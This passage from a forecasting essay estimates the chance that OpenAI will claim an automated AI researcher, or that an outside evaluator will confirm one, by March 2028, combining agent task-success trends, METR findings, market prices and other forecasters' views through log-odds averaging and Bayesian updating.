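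OpenAI also judged its intern goal by a generous definition. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks "under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet in the previous six months, over half of the agents' successful 4–8 hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI could define the researcher just as generously.

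### The trend

Anthropic's figures seem to show more advanced automation than OpenAI's. According to InfoCom, a Greek technology site, Anthropic's systems carried out 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 with people supervising only the general direction, up from 1% in March. But Naam notes in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* that Anthropic's chart shows no tasks that AI completed fully autonomously. An AI system can lead a task and still need someone to correct it, so the 26% is compatible with OpenAI's figure on interventions.

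The 26% is also hard to extrapolate. If its log-odds kept rising at the same rate, the share would reach 86% in December 2026. Two measurements taken five months apart at a different company are weak support for such a steep rise.

OpenAI has published more useful data on its own agents. Between March and October 2026, their unaided success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

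We can convert these rates into rough time horizons if we assume that typical tasks in the two groups take 2.8 and 5.7 hours, and that the log-odds of success fall by a constant amount each time task length doubles. In October, the log-odds were −0.16 for the shorter tasks and −0.62 for the longer ones, a drop of 0.46 over about one doubling. The task length with a 50% success rate, where the log-odds are zero, is therefore 0.16/0.46 = 0.35 doublings below 2.8 hours, or 2.2 hours. The same method gives the other horizons in the table.

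| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months | 25 hours |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 31 minutes |

The same four percentages suggest rapid progress at 50% reliability and very slow progress at 80%. Naam reads OpenAI's chart at 80% and, after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, also gets a horizon of about 16 minutes. He finds that the horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's chart had implied. However, the 80% estimates are sensitive to small changes in success rates. If the October success rate on the longer tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes.

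The evaluator version requires the system to complete half of month-long projects, so the 50% row applies. A horizon of 160 hours is 6.2 doublings above 2.2 hours and would be reached in about May 2029 at the current pace. METR's work at Anthropic took 11 weeks, so OpenAI would need the system by about the start of 2028 to leave time for an evaluation. Meeting that date would require the horizon to double every 2.4 months, about twice the current pace.

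Progress could speed up that much if AI systems accelerate their own development, but the evidence for this is mixed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is only 17% faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for the period since late 2024.

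The success rates may also overstate progress. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. In addition, a project fails if any essential part fails. The agents succeeded on 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, 35% that involved launching training runs and 79% that involved monitoring them. If a project needed one task of each kind, with independent outcomes and no second attempts, an agent would complete 12% of such projects.

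A researcher also needs ideas. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This may be starting to change at OpenAI. Infobae reports that one researcher who worked on GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, credited Codex with key insights, but staff working on the later stages of training still credited people with all the main ideas.

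A reasonable estimate is a 20% chance that OpenAI will have a good enough system by the start of 2028. If there is a 60% chance that an evaluator then gets access and publishes a clear finding in time, the trend-based forecast for the evaluator version is 0.20 × 0.60 = 12%. For the company version, 60% seems reasonable. Agents that complete half of three-day tasks unaided would give OpenAI plenty to base an announcement on, but it could change its plans or standards.

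### The price

No market discussed so far covers an automated researcher. Metaculus' question on weakly general AI spans the right period, but its criteria include a video game. The nearest real-money contract is Polymarket's on whether OpenAI will announce AGI before 2027, which stood at 14% in May 2026. Like the automated-researcher forecast, it depends on a statement by OpenAI, but AGI is a broader claim and the deadline is 15 months earlier.

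Le's average correction for long-dated contracts reduces the 14% to an 8% chance over about seven and a half months. If the hazard rate is constant, the chance over the 16 months to the end of March 2028 is 1 − 0.92^(16/7.5), or 16%.

The forecaster still has to convert the 16% probability of an AGI announcement into a probability for a researcher. Suppose OpenAI would certainly claim the researcher if it had announced AGI, and would have a one-in-three chance of claiming it otherwise. The probability for the company version is then 0.16 + 0.84/3 = 44%. If an evaluator's finding has a 40% chance after an AGI announcement and a 10% chance without one, the probability for the evaluator version is 15%. Most of the 44% comes from the invented one-in-three chance, so this input deserves little weight.

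### Other people's forecasts

Eli Lifland, one of the researchers behind *AI 2027*, moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 after reading METR's study of Anthropic. Zvi, who quotes him, puts the chance of such a system in 2027 at "not so far under 50%". A superhuman AI researcher is an AI that could take over AI research, a higher standard than either version requires. These forecasts also cover every company and assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

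A slowdown is quite possible. Pachocki expects voluntary slowdowns to become common until companies agree on shared safety standards (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). But partial restrictions may have little effect. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but increased use by other models offset about 85% of the drop.

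Suppose there is a 25% chance of a serious slowdown, which would prevent any developer from building a superhuman AI researcher by March 2028, and a 50% chance that one is built by then if there is no slowdown. The overall chance is then 0.75 × 0.50 = 37.5%. If OpenAI would claim to have its own AI researcher in 90% of cases where a superhuman one exists somewhere and 50% of cases where none does, the probability for the company version is 0.375 × 0.90 + 0.625 × 0.50 = 65%. For the evaluator version, suppose OpenAI would have a superhuman system in time in 70% of the cases where one exists, and an evaluator would confirm it in 60% of those. The probability is then 0.375 × 0.70 × 0.60 = 16%. This may be somewhat low because it leaves out systems that meet the evaluator's threshold without being superhuman.

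### Averaging the log-odds

To combine the four estimates, we convert each probability p to log-odds, multiply the log-odds by a weight w and add up the results. The weights must sum to 1.

Combined log-odds = Σ w × ln(p/(1 − p))

| Input | Weight | Company version | Evaluator version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 25% | 59% | 29% |
| Trend | 40% | 60% | 12% |
| Price | 10% | 44% | 15% |
| Other forecasts | 25% | 65% | 16% |
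| Weighted average of log-odds | | 59% | 17% |
| Weighted average of probabilities | | 59% | 18% |

For the evaluator version, the weighted sum is −1.61, which converts back to a probability of 17%. The weights are judgements. The trend has the most weight because it is the only input that measures OpenAI's agents directly.

The plain average gives almost the same answers here because no input is extreme. If the trend had given the evaluator version 1% instead of 12%, the plain average would have fallen to 13% and the log-odds average to 7%. Averaging log-odds is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds, as Freitas-Groff did, so very low inputs have a lot of influence. This helps when a 1% forecast is well founded, but one careless forecast of 0.01% can also lower the combined forecast sharply.

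### Should the combined forecast be more extreme?

Some forecasters "extremise" the combined forecast by multiplying its log-odds by a number above 1, which pushes the probability away from 50%. The argument for this is that each forecaster may have evidence the others lack. Suppose two people start at 50%, and each sees a different, independent piece of evidence that favours Yes by three to one. Each then forecasts 75%, so their average is also 75%. But someone who had seen both pieces would have odds of nine to one, or 90%. If both people had seen the same piece of evidence, 75% would be right and extremising would make the forecast worse.

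With a multiplier of 1.5, the company version rises from 59% to 64% and the evaluator version falls from 17% to 8%. Neither change is well justified, because the four inputs overlap and several of their components are one person's guesses.

50% may also be the wrong starting point for an event that has never happened. Suppose everyone would have given the evaluator version 5% before seeing any specific evidence. A combined forecast of 17% then means that the evidence favoured Yes, so extremising should move the forecast further above 5%. The same multiplier would raise it to 28%. A forecaster who can't decide whether extremising should raise or lower the forecast should not extremise.

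### Counting the same evidence twice

METR's study of Anthropic affects both the trend estimate and the other forecasts. Lifland's group named it as the biggest influence on their new dates. OpenAI's success rates appear in the company's own report, in the press and in Naam's essays, but all three use the same measurements.

Suppose a forecaster at 17% decides that METR's study doubles the odds, raising the forecast to 29%. The forecaster then hears that Lifland's group has moved its dates and doubles the odds again, to 45%. The second doubling counts METR's study again, except for whatever the group's own analysis added. To avoid this, the forecaster can estimate what each new source would have predicted without the evidence already used, before deciding how much weight to give it. METR's study can't have affected the base rate or the Polymarket price, because both are based on older evidence.

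The effect of a piece of news also depends on what the forecaster expected. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was surprised that METR's study surprised so many people. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Someone who believed that estimate had much less to learn from METR's figure of 1.9 than someone who expected no speed-up.

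### How far other choices move the answer

| Weights | Company version | Evaluator version |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 59% | 17% |
| Equal weights | 57% | 17% |
| 70% on the base rate, 10% on each other input | 58% | 24% |
| 70% on the trend, 10% on each other input | 59% | 14% |
| 70% on the price, 10% on each other input | 49% | 16% |
| 70% on the other forecasts, 10% on each other input | 62% | 16% |

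Changing the weights moves the combined forecast by at most 13 percentage points for the company version and 10 for the evaluator version. The inputs matter at least as much. With the original weights, raising only the trend estimate from 40% to 80% raises the company version's forecast from 51% to 68%. Raising it from 5% to 30% for the evaluator version raises that forecast from 12% to 24%. None of these changes closes the gap between the two versions, so who judges the milestone affects the forecast more than how the inputs are weighted.

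The inputs' agreement is also less reassuring than it looks, because several of them rely on the same guesses about how willing OpenAI is to make an announcement and how likely an evaluator is to publish in time. An error in those guesses would affect every input that relies on them.

### What news should change the forecast

By Bayes' rule, news multiplies the odds of Yes by the chance of seeing that news if the answer will be Yes, divided by the chance if the answer will be No. If OpenAI would publicly postpone its goal in 5% of the cases that end in Yes and 30% of those that end in No, a postponement would multiply the odds by 1/6 and lower the forecast for the company version from 59% to 20%.

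The table applies this to other possible news. All of the factors are judgements.

| News | Company version | Evaluator version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI postpones the goal | × 1/6, to 20% | × 1/3, to 6% |
| By April 2027, agents complete over 75% of 4–8 hour tasks unaided | × 1.5, to 69% | × 3, to 38% |
| In April 2027, that share is still below 45% | × 2/3, to 49% | × 1/3, to 6% |
| The leading companies agree to pause for at least six months | × 1/3, to 33% | × 1/4, to 5% |
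| OpenAI gives an outside evaluator the kind of access METR had at Anthropic | No change | × 2, to 29% |

The thresholds for the success rate allow for the existing trend. If the log-odds of success keep rising as they did from March to October 2026, agents will complete about 62% of 4–8 hour tasks unaided in April 2027. A report of 62% would therefore be little reason to change either forecast, even if the press presented it as a breakthrough.

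The probabilities of the two versions should also change differently as time passes. With a constant hazard rate, 12 months without an announcement would reduce the company version's probability from 59% to 20%. But OpenAI announced that it had met its intern goal in the month the goal was due, so it may well wait until early 2028 to make a claim about the researcher. If 2027 passes without an announcement, the company version's probability should therefore fall only slightly. The evaluator version's probability should fall faster, because an evaluation takes months. If no evaluator has started work by February 2028, there will be little time left for that version to resolve Yes.
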